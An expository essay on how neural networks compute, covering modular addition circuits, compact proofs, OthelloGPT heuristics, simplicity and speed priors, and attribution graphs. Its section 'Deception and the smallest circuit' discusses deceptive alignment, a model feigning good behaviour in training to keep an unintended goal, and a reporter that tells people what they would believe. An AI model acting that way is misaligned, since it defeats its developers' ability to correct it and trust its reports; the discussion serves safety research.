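The clock method multiplies the coordinates of two points on a circle to add their angles. The pizza method only averages the two points to get their midpoint. On a 12-hour clock face, the midpoint of 8 and 6 lies towards 7, and the midpoint of 12 and 2 lies towards 1. Both pairs add up to 2, and every pair with that sum has its midpoint on the line through the centre that joins 1 and 7. A network can therefore find the sum by working out which line the midpoint is on, or which pair of opposite pizza slices it is in.

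This fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 10 and 4 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 9 and 3, although the answers are 2 and 12. The weakness shows up in the score that one circle gives a candidate answer c:

pizza score = |cos(180° × k(a − b)/59)| × cos(360° × k(a + b − c)/59)

The second factor is the clock method's score. The first factor shrinks towards zero as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle. A pizza network makes up for this by using several circles with different spacings, since a pair that is opposite on one circle is usually closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a pizza network, it got 32.8 percent of problems right, and with three circles it got 91.4 percent. A clock network with three circles got every problem right.

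The clock algorithm needs multiplication, which attention can do easily because its weights depend on the input and scale whatever it copies. The pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which MLP neurons can easily compute. Zhong and colleagues varied how far attention could depart from a constant, and the networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock as attention became more flexible. Wider networks needed more flexible attention before they switched. Many networks used neither algorithm. Only 34 percent of one-layer networks and 6 to 12 percent of networks with two to four layers arranged the numbers in clean circles, though the threshold for a clean circle was strict, so some of the others may have come close.

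In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that clock and pizza are different methods. They downloaded one of Zhong's clock networks and looked at the inputs to its neurons, grouped by frequency. The inputs formed the same flat disc as in a pizza network. Adding two points on a circle produces this shape. They also trained hundreds of networks and found that the two designs were almost indistinguishable on this measure. They conclude that the clock method does not occur naturally in practice.

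The dispute is about how a network combines the two numbers. Nanda and colleagues left this step partly open because they did not explain how the MLP computes its outputs, as *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out. Their evidence for the circles and for the form of the final scores still stands.

A more abstract description may fit both kinds of network. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that each frequency narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, much as a remainder does, and that the frequencies together leave only one. In Nanda's network, for example, a single frequency could leave several answers almost tied. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) similarly describes the shared addition circuit in Llama-3.1-8B as parallel computations that are each ambiguous but together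 determine the answer. So whether these networks learned one algorithm or several depends partly on how detailed the description is.

### How short a proof can be

Someone who understands how a network finds the largest of four numbers should be able to show that it is usually right without trying every input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to measure the quality of an explanation, by converting it into a proof of a lower bound on the network's accuracy. A better explanation should give a shorter proof, a higher guaranteed accuracy, or both.

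Researchers trained 151 small transformers, each with one layer, one attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks were right 99.92 percent of the time on average. Their method is easy to describe: the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Increasing a number by one multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so a number five higher than another gets almost 500 times as much.

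The table shows three of the 102 kinds of proof the researchers tried. The last column estimates how many free quantities someone would still have to measure after accepting the explanation.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% | 1 billion |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
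| Check combinations of two numbers | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |

The middle proof works because a network this simple must get a sequence right if it gets certain simpler sequences right. The simpler sequences contain only the largest number, the last number and one other. The shortest proof also uses the fact that attention depends mainly on a number's size. It groups the numbers well below the maximum and assumes the worst case for the whole group.

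The network's actual accuracy can be higher than the guaranteed 70 percent. The proof has to allow for the worst possible effect of whatever the explanation leaves out, which is mostly small, patternless variation in the weights. In the matrix that determines attention, the pattern that gives larger numbers more attention is about 600 times as strong as the next one. But that matrix is the product of four others, and the proofs that take the least computation simplify each of the four before multiplying. Each simplification leaves a small error, and because these proofs don't track how the errors combine, they must allow for all of them adding together rather than cancelling out.

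A hundred errors of size 0.1 with random signs usually add up to about 1, but in the worst case they add up to 10. In Gross and colleagues' networks, the worst-case total was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. Multiplying the matrices out would solve this, but a short proof is meant to avoid that work. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors cancel. If so, a network with a simple main mechanism can still lack a short, complete explanation.

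A weak guarantee could also mean that nobody has found the right proof yet, but some evidence suggests that the measure tracks understanding. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applied it to networks trained on a family of operations that includes modular addition. The proposed explanation gave good guarantees for a large fraction of the networks, and many of the others turned out to work differently from the explanation.

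Scaling up is harder. Gross and colleagues' networks had no MLPs, and the researchers could only slightly shorten the part of the proof about copying. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies writing the proofs by hand as the main bottleneck for larger models. It proposes starting from crosscoders, which learn a set of features shared by all of a model's layers.

### Legal moves in Othello

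In the board game Othello, players may place a disc on an empty square if a straight or diagonal line from it runs through one or more opposing discs and ends at one of their own. The discs in between then change colour. OthelloGPT, an 8-layer transformer with 25 million weights, learned from lists of random legal moves, and its top choice is illegal about once in 10,000 predictions.

Probes can read the colour of each square from OthelloGPT's middle layers, and editing that information changes which moves the model predicts. The 2024 post *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* examined how the model computes the board state. One neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as opposing discs if the opponent has just played A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. The rule covers one small part of the board and is sometimes wrong, because B4 or C4 may hold a disc of the other colour. Later layers then correct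 the mistake.

Other neurons detect arrangements that make a particular move legal. Neurons in three of the middle layers identify 75 percent of the 1,036 such arrangements almost perfectly. Removing one of these middle-layer neurons lowers the probability of its move by only about 1.5 percent on average. Still other neurons respond to how many moves have been played, since a corner is almost never available early on.

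The short rule for a legal move generates all 1,036 arrangements, even though a mass of neurons like this looks like the opposite of an algorithm. Applying the rule to every square, direction and possible line length gives 672 arrangements along rows and columns and 364 along diagonals. A program could loop over them, but a network that checks them all at once needs something like a separate detector for each. One commenter on the post argued that a program for legal moves would look like a mass of unrelated checks if run on parallel hardware.

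This defence works less well for the rule about A4, which is only usually true. There, the model may be limited by its depth. The obvious way to reconstruct the board is to update it after every move, which takes up to 60 dependent steps, but the model has only 8 layers. It also can't reuse a finished board from an earlier position, because that board is available only in the upper layers. Another commenter concluded that rough guesses, refined layer by layer, may be close to the best this architecture can do. The post is an interim report and leaves open whether the model also has a compact algorithm.

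Board games don't always produce this result. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found that the chess network Leela represents the best future moves internally, and that its choice of move depends on these representations in some positions.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

A network with enough layers for a tidy solution can still learn a messy one, so limited depth is not the only cause of messy internals. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives an example, comparing two networks that draw the same skull. Each takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, so one picture shows everything the network does. Each neuron's responses to all the pixels can also be shown as a picture.

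One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose their favourites among 15 images and a program bred new networks from them. Kumar and colleagues trained the other, which has the same architecture, by gradient descent from random weights to copy the first network's image of a skull, and the two images look identical.

The evolved network builds its skull from 24 distinct internal patterns. Left-right symmetry appears early, and separate neurons handle the eyes, nose and mouth. Changing a single weight can open the mouth or make the skull wink. The trained network's output is symmetric, but none of its 12 internal layers is, and changing any weight distorts the image. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's internals fractured, because separate mechanisms handle what could be one concept, and entangled, because features that should be independent affect one another.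 They hypothesise that ordinary training tends to produce such internals, including in language models.

The evidence from language models is much more limited. GPT-3 could add 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but got 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese wrong in all three attempts. GPT-4 didn't make this mistake, but Kumar and colleagues can't tell whether it has one method for adding or just covers more cases. They also cite the heuristics found in OthelloGPT and in Nikankin's arithmetic study. Llama-3.1-8B is evidence against the hypothesis, because it reuses the same neurons to add plain numbers, months and weekdays, and the hypothesis predicts that such sharing should be rare.

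A network that draws one picture is very different from a language model. Kumar and colleagues call their domain a toy and accept that language models may already have design features that help. The difference in data seems more important. Nothing in the skull experiment rewards a network for treating the two halves of a face as the same thing, whereas a language model has to add numbers in thousands of contexts. Kumar and colleagues suggest that training on many skulls might produce a unified solution, but they did not test this. They also argue that data will always be scarce at the edge of human knowledge, where good generalisation matters most.

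The comparison also favours the evolved network because people picked its ancestors by eye, which rewards symmetry and images that change in interesting ways, whereas the trained network only had to match the pixels.

### Four possible causes

A network's internals may be messy because nothing penalises it for using capacity it doesn't need. If so, a smaller network or stronger weight decay should produce fewer, more general mechanisms. This happened in Nanda's network, which dropped its memorised answers only under regularisation. Zhong and colleagues suspect that weight decay also made some spare pizza circles irrelevant to the answer.

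A second possibility is that many weight settings give the same outputs, and training does not favor the simpler ones. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes such solutions as equivalent on ordinary data but different under intervention. If many settings do work equally well, retraining from new random weights should produce different mechanisms, and more varied data should rule some of them out. Zhong's networks did vary a great deal, but Gross's 151 networks all learned the same method. More variety does seem to narrow the possibilities, since Méloux and colleagues found fewer valid explanations for small networks trained on several tasks.

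Superposition, in which several features share the same neurons, could also make a simple mechanism look complicated. If so, widening the network should make its neurons easier to interpret without changing the algorithm. Kumar and colleagues tested a related idea on a network trained to produce an image of a skull. They examined combinations of neurons instead of single ones, and the network still looked disorderly. Superposition therefore probably doesn't explain that case, and they think superposition is more likely a consequence of fractured internals.

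The last explanation is that gradient descent learns in small steps, each of which reduces the current error. A network might learn the left half of the skull, then the right, and never merge them. If so, the order of training should matter, and teaching symmetry first should produce simpler internal mechanisms. In the ancestry of the evolved skull, symmetry did appear long before anything like a face. But Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment in which evolving networks toward a fixed target image also made them bloated, so the fixed target may matter as much as the small steps. Kumar and colleagues also doubt that anyone could work out the best order for training on all the text on the internet.

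Training OthelloGPT at several widths would help separate two of these causes. Commenters on the post suggested trying a narrower network, partly to see whether it would find a more general method. If spare capacity is the problem, the narrower network should have fewer, more general rules. If the difficulty comes from shared neurons, it should have about as many rules as before, but packed more tightly and harder to read.

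## Circuit size, speed and description length as priors of training

The two skull networks compute the same function, so a preference for simple functions can't explain why training produced the messier one. Explaining that requires knowing which mechanism a learner prefers among several that give the same answers. A prior expresses such a preference by giving each candidate a weight before the learner has seen any data. Researchers have proposed priors based on program length, running time, and circuit size or depth, and these can favour quite different mechanisms.

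### Five priors

Ray Solomonoff's learner halves the weight of a program p for every extra bit of its length |p|:

weight(p) = 2^(−|p|)

A description-length prior gives a program of L bits a weight of 2^(−L), so a program that is ten bits longer gets 1/1,024 of the weight. A function's Kolmogorov complexity, K, is the length of the shortest program that computes it. The weights of all programs that compute the function add up to roughly 2^(−K). A program's running time does not affect its weight.

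Leonid Levin's cost includes running time on a logarithmic scale. For a program that takes t steps, it is

cost(p) = |p| + log₂ t

One extra bit of length costs as much as doubling the running time.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior imagines running all programs in phases. In phase i, a program can run for 2^(i − |p|) steps, so short programs get more time, and each phase counts half as much as the one before. The weight of an output x is

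S(x) = Σᵢ 2^(−i) × Σₚ 2^(−|p|)

where the second sum covers the programs that produce x within phase i. A program that takes t steps first finishes in phase |p| + log₂ t, so its total weight is about 2^(−2|p|)/t. Doubling the running time halves this weight, while one extra bit of length divides it by four. Despite its name, the speed prior therefore penalises length more heavily, relative to time, than Levin's cost does.

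The other two priors apply to circuits. Jacot (2026), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, notes that there are at most (3T²)^T circuits with T gates, because each gate is one of three types and takes its inputs from at most two of the T gates. A prior on circuit size has to fall fast enough to outweigh this growing number, for example

weight(C) ∝ 2^(−T × log₂(4T²))

This comes to about 22 bits per gate for a circuit of 1,000 gates. In *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger accordingly describes the number of gates as a type of description length. A prior on circuit depth gives a circuit of depth D a weight proportional to 2^(−D). It also needs a preference among circuits of the same depth to be a proper probability distribution, since these circuits can have any width.

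### The priors applied to two-step facts

In the earlier example with 1,000 entities and 10 relations, a model could answer two-step questions from one composed table, from two copies of the fact table in different layers, or from a single copy used in a loop. The table below scores each method under each prior, and the lowest score in each column is preferred. The scores leave out the few bits needed for the lookup instructions. For the last column, finding one of N entries by repeated two-way choices takes about log₂ N rounds.

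| Method | Program length in bits | Levin's cost | Schmidhuber's cost | Entries in use | Depth in rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composed table | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 100,000 | 17 |
| Two copies | 200,000 | 200,001 | 400,001 | 20,000 | 28 |
| One table in a loop | 100,000 | 100,001 | 200,001 | 20,000 | 28 |

The first three priors favour the loop. Its second lookup doubles the running time, but this adds only one bit to the penalty, while the loop saves 900,000 bits. The loop and the two copies tie under circuit size. Only the depth prior favours the composed table.

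The result for depth assumes, unrealistically, that a bigger table takes hardly any longer to read. A commenter on Hubinger's post proposed counting the time signals need to cross a physical circuit. In three dimensions, the time to reach any of N entries grows at least as fast as the cube root of N. That gives about 46 units for the composed table and 2 × 21.5, or 43, for two lookups in the smaller one, so the chain is slightly faster. For three-step questions, the composed table takes 100 units and the chain takes 65.

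### Which costs a transformer has

A forward pass takes the same time whatever it computes. An 80-layer model that has its answer by layer 10 still runs the other 70 layers, so finishing early gives it no advantage in training. A second lookup that depends on the first adds no running time if a layer is free for it, but no further step is possible after the last layer.

Weights take up capacity that the model could use for something else, and weight decay penalises them. A step that an ordinary transformer repeats in three layers therefore takes up three times the capacity and incurs three times the penalty.

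This suggests that the prior of training resembles a penalty on circuit size, with a hard limit on depth. Unlike a penalty on program length, it grows each time a step is repeated in sequence, because each repetition needs more weights. It also differs from a speed prior, since it doesn't penalize the number of steps itself within the depth limit.

Circuit size doesn't exactly match the prior of training either, because a transformer applies the same weights at every position in the text. Parallel lookups, as in comparing two people's ages, can share one stored table, whereas chained lookups need a copy in each of two layers. Both tasks count as two lookups in circuit size, but the parallel task needs half as many weights to store the table. Sharing weights across positions but not across layers therefore favors parallel solutions, even when the transformer has layers to spare.

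The argument also suggests that a model should memorise combined answers when they rely on a fact that rarely serves as a second step. Suppose m different training questions require looking up Stevie Wonder's mother as the second step. Storing the m final answers takes m entries, while storing a second copy of the fact in the upper layers takes one. Once the model can do the first lookup, the second copy therefore takes fewer entries whenever m is greater than one. Facts that rarely serve as a second step would have no second copy, which fits the experiments with made-up entities. This comparison counts only the entries a finished mechanism needs and ignores how easily training finds it.

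### Separate layers and circuit size

The closest formal result for networks with separate layers is Jacot's. He considers functions whose outputs are real numbers, which a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates can only approximate. Let C(f, ε) be the number of gates in the smallest circuit that approximates a function f within an error ε. He classifies functions by a rate γ:

C(f, ε) ≤ c × ε^(−γ)

Halving the error takes four times as many gates if γ = 2 and about 262,000 times as many if γ = 18. Jacot estimates that γ is about 18 for language modelling, based on how slowly the error of language models falls with more data.

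Finding the smallest circuit that fits some data is hard, and no known method is much better than trying every circuit. Jacot proves that when γ is greater than 2, the set of functions with a given approximation cost is convex up to a constant factor, so averaging functions in the set gives another function of about the same cost. The proof approximates a sum of many functions by sampling them, using many rough approximations and a few precise ones. In simpler networks, this kind of convexity has helped researchers prove that training doesn't get stuck in poor solutions.

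Jacot then links circuits to residual networks. He measures the complexity of a network's weights θ. A simplified version of his measure is

R(θ) = Σᵢ |θᵢ| × ‖∂f/∂θᵢ‖

The second factor is how strongly the output depends on weight i, so a large weight that barely affects the output adds little to R. If R is low, one can remove most of the connections without changing the output much. Keeping about (R/ε)² connections is enough for an error of ε, so for a network with R = 10, roughly 10,000 connections are enough for an error of 0.1, whatever its original size.

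His main theorem bounds this complexity from both sides by showing that a small circuit can be turned into a network of low complexity, and such a network back into a small circuit. Minimising the complexity therefore gives a circuit with at most the square of the smallest possible number of gates. If the smallest circuit has 20,000 gates, the theorem allows 400 million. In the example with two-step facts, the composed table is only five times as large as the two copies, so the theorem is too loose to predict which of them training would produce.

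It also has several other gaps:

- The network can be as deep and wide as necessary, so there is no depth cap.
- The theorem covers residual networks without attention, and only functions that don't change too abruptly.
- The complexity measure isn't the ordinary weight penalty used in training.
- Jacot hasn't proved that gradient descent minimises it, and describes that as a future goal.

One half of the theorem uses a measure of size that favours circuits with few, wide layers. If layer l has nₗ gates, this size is (Σₗ nₗ^(2/3))^(3/2). A thousand gates have size 1,000 in a single layer but about 3,160 in ten layers of 100. Jacot thinks this is probably an artefact of the proof or of his complexity measure, rather than a preference for parallel computation.

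### Shared layers and program length

If the difference between program length and circuit size comes from repeated steps, sharing weights across layers should remove it. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves a result of this kind for looped transformers that store each weight with a fixed number of bits. Let δ be the smallest step between possible weight values. For a function f with Kolmogorov complexity K, the smallest weights that compute it satisfy

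min ‖θ‖² / δ² ≈ K / log₂ K

and the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K grows. If every non-zero weight is plus or minus δ, the left side is simply the number of non-zero weights.

The logarithm comes from the positions of the weights. A fixed-precision weight can hold only a fixed amount of information in its value, but its position holds more as the matrix grows. A function with K of one million bits would need about 50,000 non-zero weights, each holding about 20 bits. Conversely, listing any such network's non-zero weights and their positions gives a program of almost the same length.

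The approximation becomes accurate very slowly. For a million bits, the formula in Musat's construction gives about 376,000 non-zero weights instead of the limiting 50,000. Even for a trillion bits, it gives about twice the limiting number. A better construction might need fewer weights, but the theorem itself doesn't imply anything precise about networks of a particular size.

The looped transformer in the proof can also run for any number of steps, with a context that grows at each one. Running time is therefore unlimited and carries no penalty, as in Solomonoff's prior. Real looped models usually run for a few passes, so they can't run a program that needs a million steps, no matter how short it is.

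The theorem applies only to the global optimum, the best possible weight setting, and only when the strength of the weight penalty suits the complexity of the task. No algorithm can compute K for every function, so no training method can always reach that optimum. Musat also asked whether random weights give something like Solomonoff's prior over functions, and his partial answer is no. As networks with independently drawn weights grow larger, either almost none of the networks have small weights or almost all of them never produce any output.

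Jacot's and Musat's theorems together support the weight-sharing argument in outline. The natural measure of a network's weights tracks circuit size when layers have separate weights, and program length when they share weights. But the proofs differ in much more than weight sharing, including the architecture, the measure of weights and whether the network has to compute the function exactly.

### Simple functions take up more room

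Another argument is that training favours simple functions because more weight settings implement them. Some researchers have therefore described deep learning as a low-compute approximation of Solomonoff's learner, but others disputed the comparison in online discussions in 2024.

If all programs are 100 bits long and a function needs only 10 of those bits, the other 90 can take any value, so 2⁹⁰ programs compute it, or one in 1,024. A function that needs 20 bits is computed by about one program in a million. Choosing programs uniformly at random therefore favours simple functions exponentially, without any explicit reward for shortness. When the argument is applied to a neural network, weight settings take the place of programs.

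Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, derived error bounds for both cases. For programs, he considers a learner that updates its beliefs over all programs of a fixed length, but stops any program that exceeds a limit on time or memory. The learner's total error is at most the error of any program within the limits plus that program's description length. Programs can use time up to the limit without penalty but none beyond it, much as transformers can with layers, though his programs can reuse code in a loop.

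For a neural network, let w* be a weight setting that predicts the data well. Let C be the number of bits needed to locate it, which is −log₂ of the share of all weight settings that make nearly the same predictions, within a tolerance ε. After N examples,

total error ≤ C + N × ε + total error of w*

Suppose a fraction 2^(−1,000) of all weight settings behaves almost like w*. With ε = 0.01 and 10,000 examples, the learner's extra error is at most 1,000 + 100 bits, or 0.11 bits per example. The examples don't have to come from a fixed distribution, so the bound also covers inputs unlike those in training, provided w* predicts them well.

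Bushnaq only conjectures that program learners and neural networks are nearly interchangeable. He expects program learners to do about as well as networks, given enough time and memory to simulate them. The converse is probably false for an arbitrary architecture, and he hasn't been able to prove it even for transformers that write out a chain of thought. Unlike unused bits in a program, unused weights in a network tend to interfere with the computation, so a simple function might occupy less of parameter space than the analogy suggests.

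The architecture also affects which functions count as simple. *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (Mingard, 2025) studies simplified networks with discrete weights, each of which corresponds to a logical formula made of ANDs joined by ORs. The shortest formula for a function corresponds to the smallest weights that compute it, and random weights exponentially favour functions with short formulas. Weight decay strengthens this bias.

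A function with a short program or a small deep circuit can still need a very large shallow circuit. Checking whether an odd number of ten bits are 1 takes a one-line program, or nine XOR gates in four rounds. As an OR of ANDs, it takes 512 terms, one for each combination with an odd count. A prior that favors small circuits under a depth cap can therefore behave very differently from one that favors short programs.

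Mingard also found that random networks prefer functions with low Kolmogorov complexity. The probability of a function with complexity K is bounded by roughly 2^(−aK), where a is 1 when the initial weights are small and falls below 1 when they are large. The networks with large initial weights generalised poorly. In *Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor*, Fink (2026) proves a related result for a layered machine. Adding depth at first moves the distribution of outputs towards algorithmic probability, the distribution given by Solomonoff's prior, which favours simple functions. With still more depth, the outputs collapse to the constants true and false.

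### What training actually reaches

These results all concern the best weights, random weights, or a learner that considers every possible setting of the weights. Gradient descent instead starts at one point and makes small changes, so it can only reach a solution through a series of steps that each help.

Gradient descent struggles to learn hidden parity rules. Suppose each input has 100 bits and the label depends on whether an odd number of ten particular bits are 1, but the learner isn't told which ten. This rule is short and needs only a tiny circuit, so any prior that favours short programs or small circuits would give it a high weight. Solving a set of linear equations finds the ten bits from little more than 100 examples. But a network that has found nine of them still predicts the label no better than chance, so training gives no signal that it is close.

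A trained network may therefore use a much larger circuit than it needs, as the gradient-trained skull network seems to. The pressure to simplify can also be weak. The composed table in the fact example takes about a million bits, or 0.003 percent of what an eight-billion-weight model could store at the capacity that Morris and colleagues measured. A model with spare capacity would be under little pressure to replace that table with two smaller ones.

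One objection to size priors comes from double descent, a pattern in which test error rises as networks approach the smallest size that fits the training data, then falls again as they get larger. Hubinger argues that if size is a proxy for speed, the fastest model that fits the data would be at the worst point on this curve. A commenter replied that these experiments mostly change width, and networks of the same depth run at about the same speed. The experiments also measure the size of the whole network, not just the part it uses. A large network could generalise better because gradient descent finds a small circuit in it more easily.

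Strong speed priors have a clearer problem with generalisation. Hubinger's example is a box of bouncing spheres that mostly collide with close neighbours during training. The shortest program checks every pair for collisions, which takes 499,500 checks for 1,000 spheres. Checking only neighbouring pairs takes 5,000 if each sphere has ten neighbours. A speed prior favours this second method, which fails once the spheres start to mix. Hubinger also notes that a speed prior favours replacing a loop with a fixed number of written-out steps, which fails when an input needs more steps.

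### Deception and the smallest circuit

AI safety researchers care about these priors because they may affect what goals a model ends up with. Deceptive alignment is the possibility that a model with a goal its developers didn't intend behaves well in training so that they will deploy it without changing that goal. Such a model would behave the same way in training as an honest one, so these priors could determine which of the two training produces.

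A preference for short programs may favour a deceptive model. Such a model can have a very short goal and use general reasoning to work out that it should behave as its trainers want. An honest model has to store the intended goal itself, which may take many more bits. A preference for speed would favour the honest model, because it can skip the reasoning about training.

How much favouring speed helps the honest model depends on the formula. Suppose the honest model's goal takes 10,000 bits to describe and the deceptive model's takes 100, but the deceptive model needs twice as many steps. Levin's measure adds one bit for the extra time, so the deceptive model still has a 9,899-bit advantage, and Schmidhuber's prior favours it even more. The penalty for time would have to grow much faster to change the outcome.

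In a fixed-depth transformer, the extra reasoning needed for deception would add no time if it fits in the available layers. It might not need many extra weights either, if the model already uses the same reasoning for other tasks. On this argument, limited depth prevents deception only when that reasoning needs more layers than the model has, and otherwise gives honesty no advantage.

Hubinger gives three objections to relying on a speed prior to prevent deception. First, a strong enough penalty on time leads to a lookup table, so any usable prior also has to reward simplicity. Second, with simplicity rewarded, a deceptive model's short goal may outweigh the penalty for its extra steps. Third, a model with memory can compute once that it should behave well, store the conclusion and look it up afterwards, which makes deception almost as fast as honesty.

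The third objection comes from Hubinger's earlier work on whether the smallest circuit for a task could be deceptive. If a task includes too many kinds of problem to store a solution for each, the smallest circuit may contain a search that finds a suitable algorithm for the problem it is given. To keep total computation low, the search should stop at the first algorithm that is good enough. Suppose it generates and tests 1,000 candidates at 110 operations each, then runs the chosen one for 100 operations. An algorithm twice as fast would save 50 of these 110,100 operations, but searching twice as long to find it would add 110,000. Hubinger expects the chosen algorithm to be a simple one that is easy to specify. If simple algorithms are more likely to be deceptive, the smallest circuit could contain a deceptive one, even though the preference for small circuits was supposed to prevent this.

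The argument establishes only a possibility. It assumes that the model searches internally over algorithms, and it does not rely on evidence that trained networks do this.

One proposed fix is to allow only circuits in which each gate's output goes to a single place. Such a circuit can't share parts between subtasks, so if the whole circuit is as small as possible, the part that solves each subtask must be too. However, the circuit would have to recompute every intermediate result for each use. A calculation that uses each result twice, over 20 successive steps, would need about a million copies of the first result. Even adding two binary digits normally reuses intermediate results.

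Similar arguments apply to eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows. Training on questions that people can check might produce a reporter that translates the model's knowledge, or one that works out what a person would believe and reports that instead. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, the original report on this problem, suggests that a penalty on computation might favour the translator, because it can reuse what the model has already computed. Hubinger thinks this is fragile, because the translator could take so many more bits to describe that its advantage in speed would not make up for them.

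He finds circuit size the most promising option, because it combines speed and simplicity without anyone having to choose the balance between them. He has no strong reason to think that this balance is right or wrong. He is sceptical that speed priors alone can solve these problems, but guesses that favouring speed more would make models safer, though possibly less capable.

If he is right, sharing weights across layers could be a step in the wrong direction. It makes training favour mechanisms more for their short program length and less for their small circuit size, and each extra pass lets the model do more reasoning that it doesn't write down. This conclusion assumes that training behaves as the weight-sharing argument suggests, which no experiment on deception has tested.

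## What wide heuristic computation means for interpreting models

If a model could reason about its own training without writing anything down, its developers could check that reasoning only by reading it in the activations. How hard this is depends partly on how the model computes. If it mostly adds up the outputs of thousands of simple rules, each rule may be easy to understand, but there may be too many for anyone to understand the model as a whole.

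### Three degrees of success

The 2024 heuristics post describes three degrees of success. In the weak form, researchers can break a single forward pass into heuristics, discard the rest of the activations and still closely reproduce the output. In the medium form, they know all the heuristics a model uses for one kind of task, such as GPT-2 small's choice between "Mary" and "John". In the strong form, they know every heuristic in the model and how the heuristics combine.

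Weak success requires only the rules that fired. An explanation of why a model answers 158 to 226 − 68 can leave out its rules about capital cities. The post also allows several explanations of the same answer, as long as each one reproduces the model's behaviour, leaves out nothing important, has no unnecessary parts and makes sense to a person. Researchers would then not have to decide which of several equally good circuits is the true one.

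One commenter objected that a system made of simple parts can still be hard to understand. A logic gate is easy to understand, but almost nobody could work out what a computer is doing from its gates. The post's author replied that people probably wouldn't need to understand many heuristics at once, and that automated methods could do much of the interpretation.

The comparison with a computer seems weaker for a wide, shallow model. If a researcher has a 90 percent chance of understanding each of ten dependent steps, they have only a 35 percent chance of following the whole chain. If ten rules each add one point to an answer's score and the researcher understands nine of them, they can account for nine of the ten points.

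But many small unexplained rules can add up. Suppose the right answer leads by 4 points, and 400 unexplained rules each add or subtract 0.1. If the signs are random, the rules typically change the lead by about 2 points, so the answer usually stays the same. If they all count against the right answer, they reduce its lead by 40 points, and the answer changes. An unusual input might align the rules this way. The heuristics post suggests that the strange strings of text attackers optimise to make a model produce whatever they want may work similarly, by activating an odd set of heuristics.

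### How much attribution graphs explain

The best-known attempt at weak success is Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), in which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 and how it names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. They trained a replacement model in which 30 million features, each active on few inputs, take the place of the MLP neurons. For each prompt, they drew an attribution graph showing the active features and their effects on one another. They then removed the weak connections and grouped related features by hand.

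In a test of the graphs on the real model, suppressing the features for Texas and activating the features for California (found with a question about Oakland) made the model answer "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the state is an intermediate step.

Graphs like these gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, by their own rough judgement. They say that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a third-party summary of the method, reports that the largest replacement model's top token matches the original model's on 50 percent of prompts. The researchers make up the difference on each prompt with "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. They also copy the attention patterns from the original model, so a graph doesn't explain why a head attends to one word and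 not another.

The choice of features can also change how serial a computation looks. When Anthropic's researchers used features that write to a single layer, paths from input to output averaged 3.7 steps. When they used features that can write to many layers, the average fell to 2.3, and the share of the paths' total strength that ran entirely through features rose from 37 to 61 percent. Path length in a graph is therefore a poor measure of how many dependent steps the model runs. Lindsey and colleagues also warn that some indirect connections in a graph may not exist in the model, so they rely most on interventions that change the model's answers.

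Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Decode have since replicated and extended the work, according to Neuronpedia, a platform for interpretability tools.

### Stricter tests need larger circuits

Explaining a model's most likely answer may take far fewer components than explaining its full output. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method for estimating which set of components of a given size best reproduces a model's full output. In a variety of models, a small set, mostly from early layers, could reconstruct the head of the output distribution (the most likely tokens). Adding more components began a distinct second phase.

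This fits the earlier evidence that upper layers mostly refine a prediction. It also means that a small circuit can reproduce a model's top answer well and leave much of the output unexplained. That could matter for safety, because a model that answers a million questions a day and gives a harmful answer once in a thousand times gives a thousand harmful answers a day, and an explanation of its usual answer may not cover any of them.

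Circuits can also be incomplete because of how researchers search for them. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) classifies the connections in a circuit as AND, OR or ADDER gates. Suppose a component reads two inputs, A and B, which are both on in a normal run and off in an altered run.

| Gate | Remove A from the normal run | Restore A in the altered run |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Output disappears | No effect |
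| OR | No effect | Output returns |
| ADDER | Output falls | Output partly returns |

Removing components misses the inputs to OR gates and restoring them misses the inputs to AND gates, so researchers need to combine the two methods to find both. A model made of overlapping heuristics would contain mostly ADDER gates, with some OR gates where backup components can take over, so removal alone would miss some of its heuristics.

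### Labelling rules automatically

Nobody can label millions of features by hand. Even reading 30 million labels, at ten seconds each, would take one person more than 28 years at eight hours a day. The hopeful view therefore depends on automated labelling, in which a language model typically writes a description of each feature from texts that activate it.

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers sometimes used automatic feature labels as a first draft, but they generally found human labels more reliable. No automatic method they tried grouped related features well enough for every graph. Even the researchers' own short labels were very rough and left out a lot of detail.

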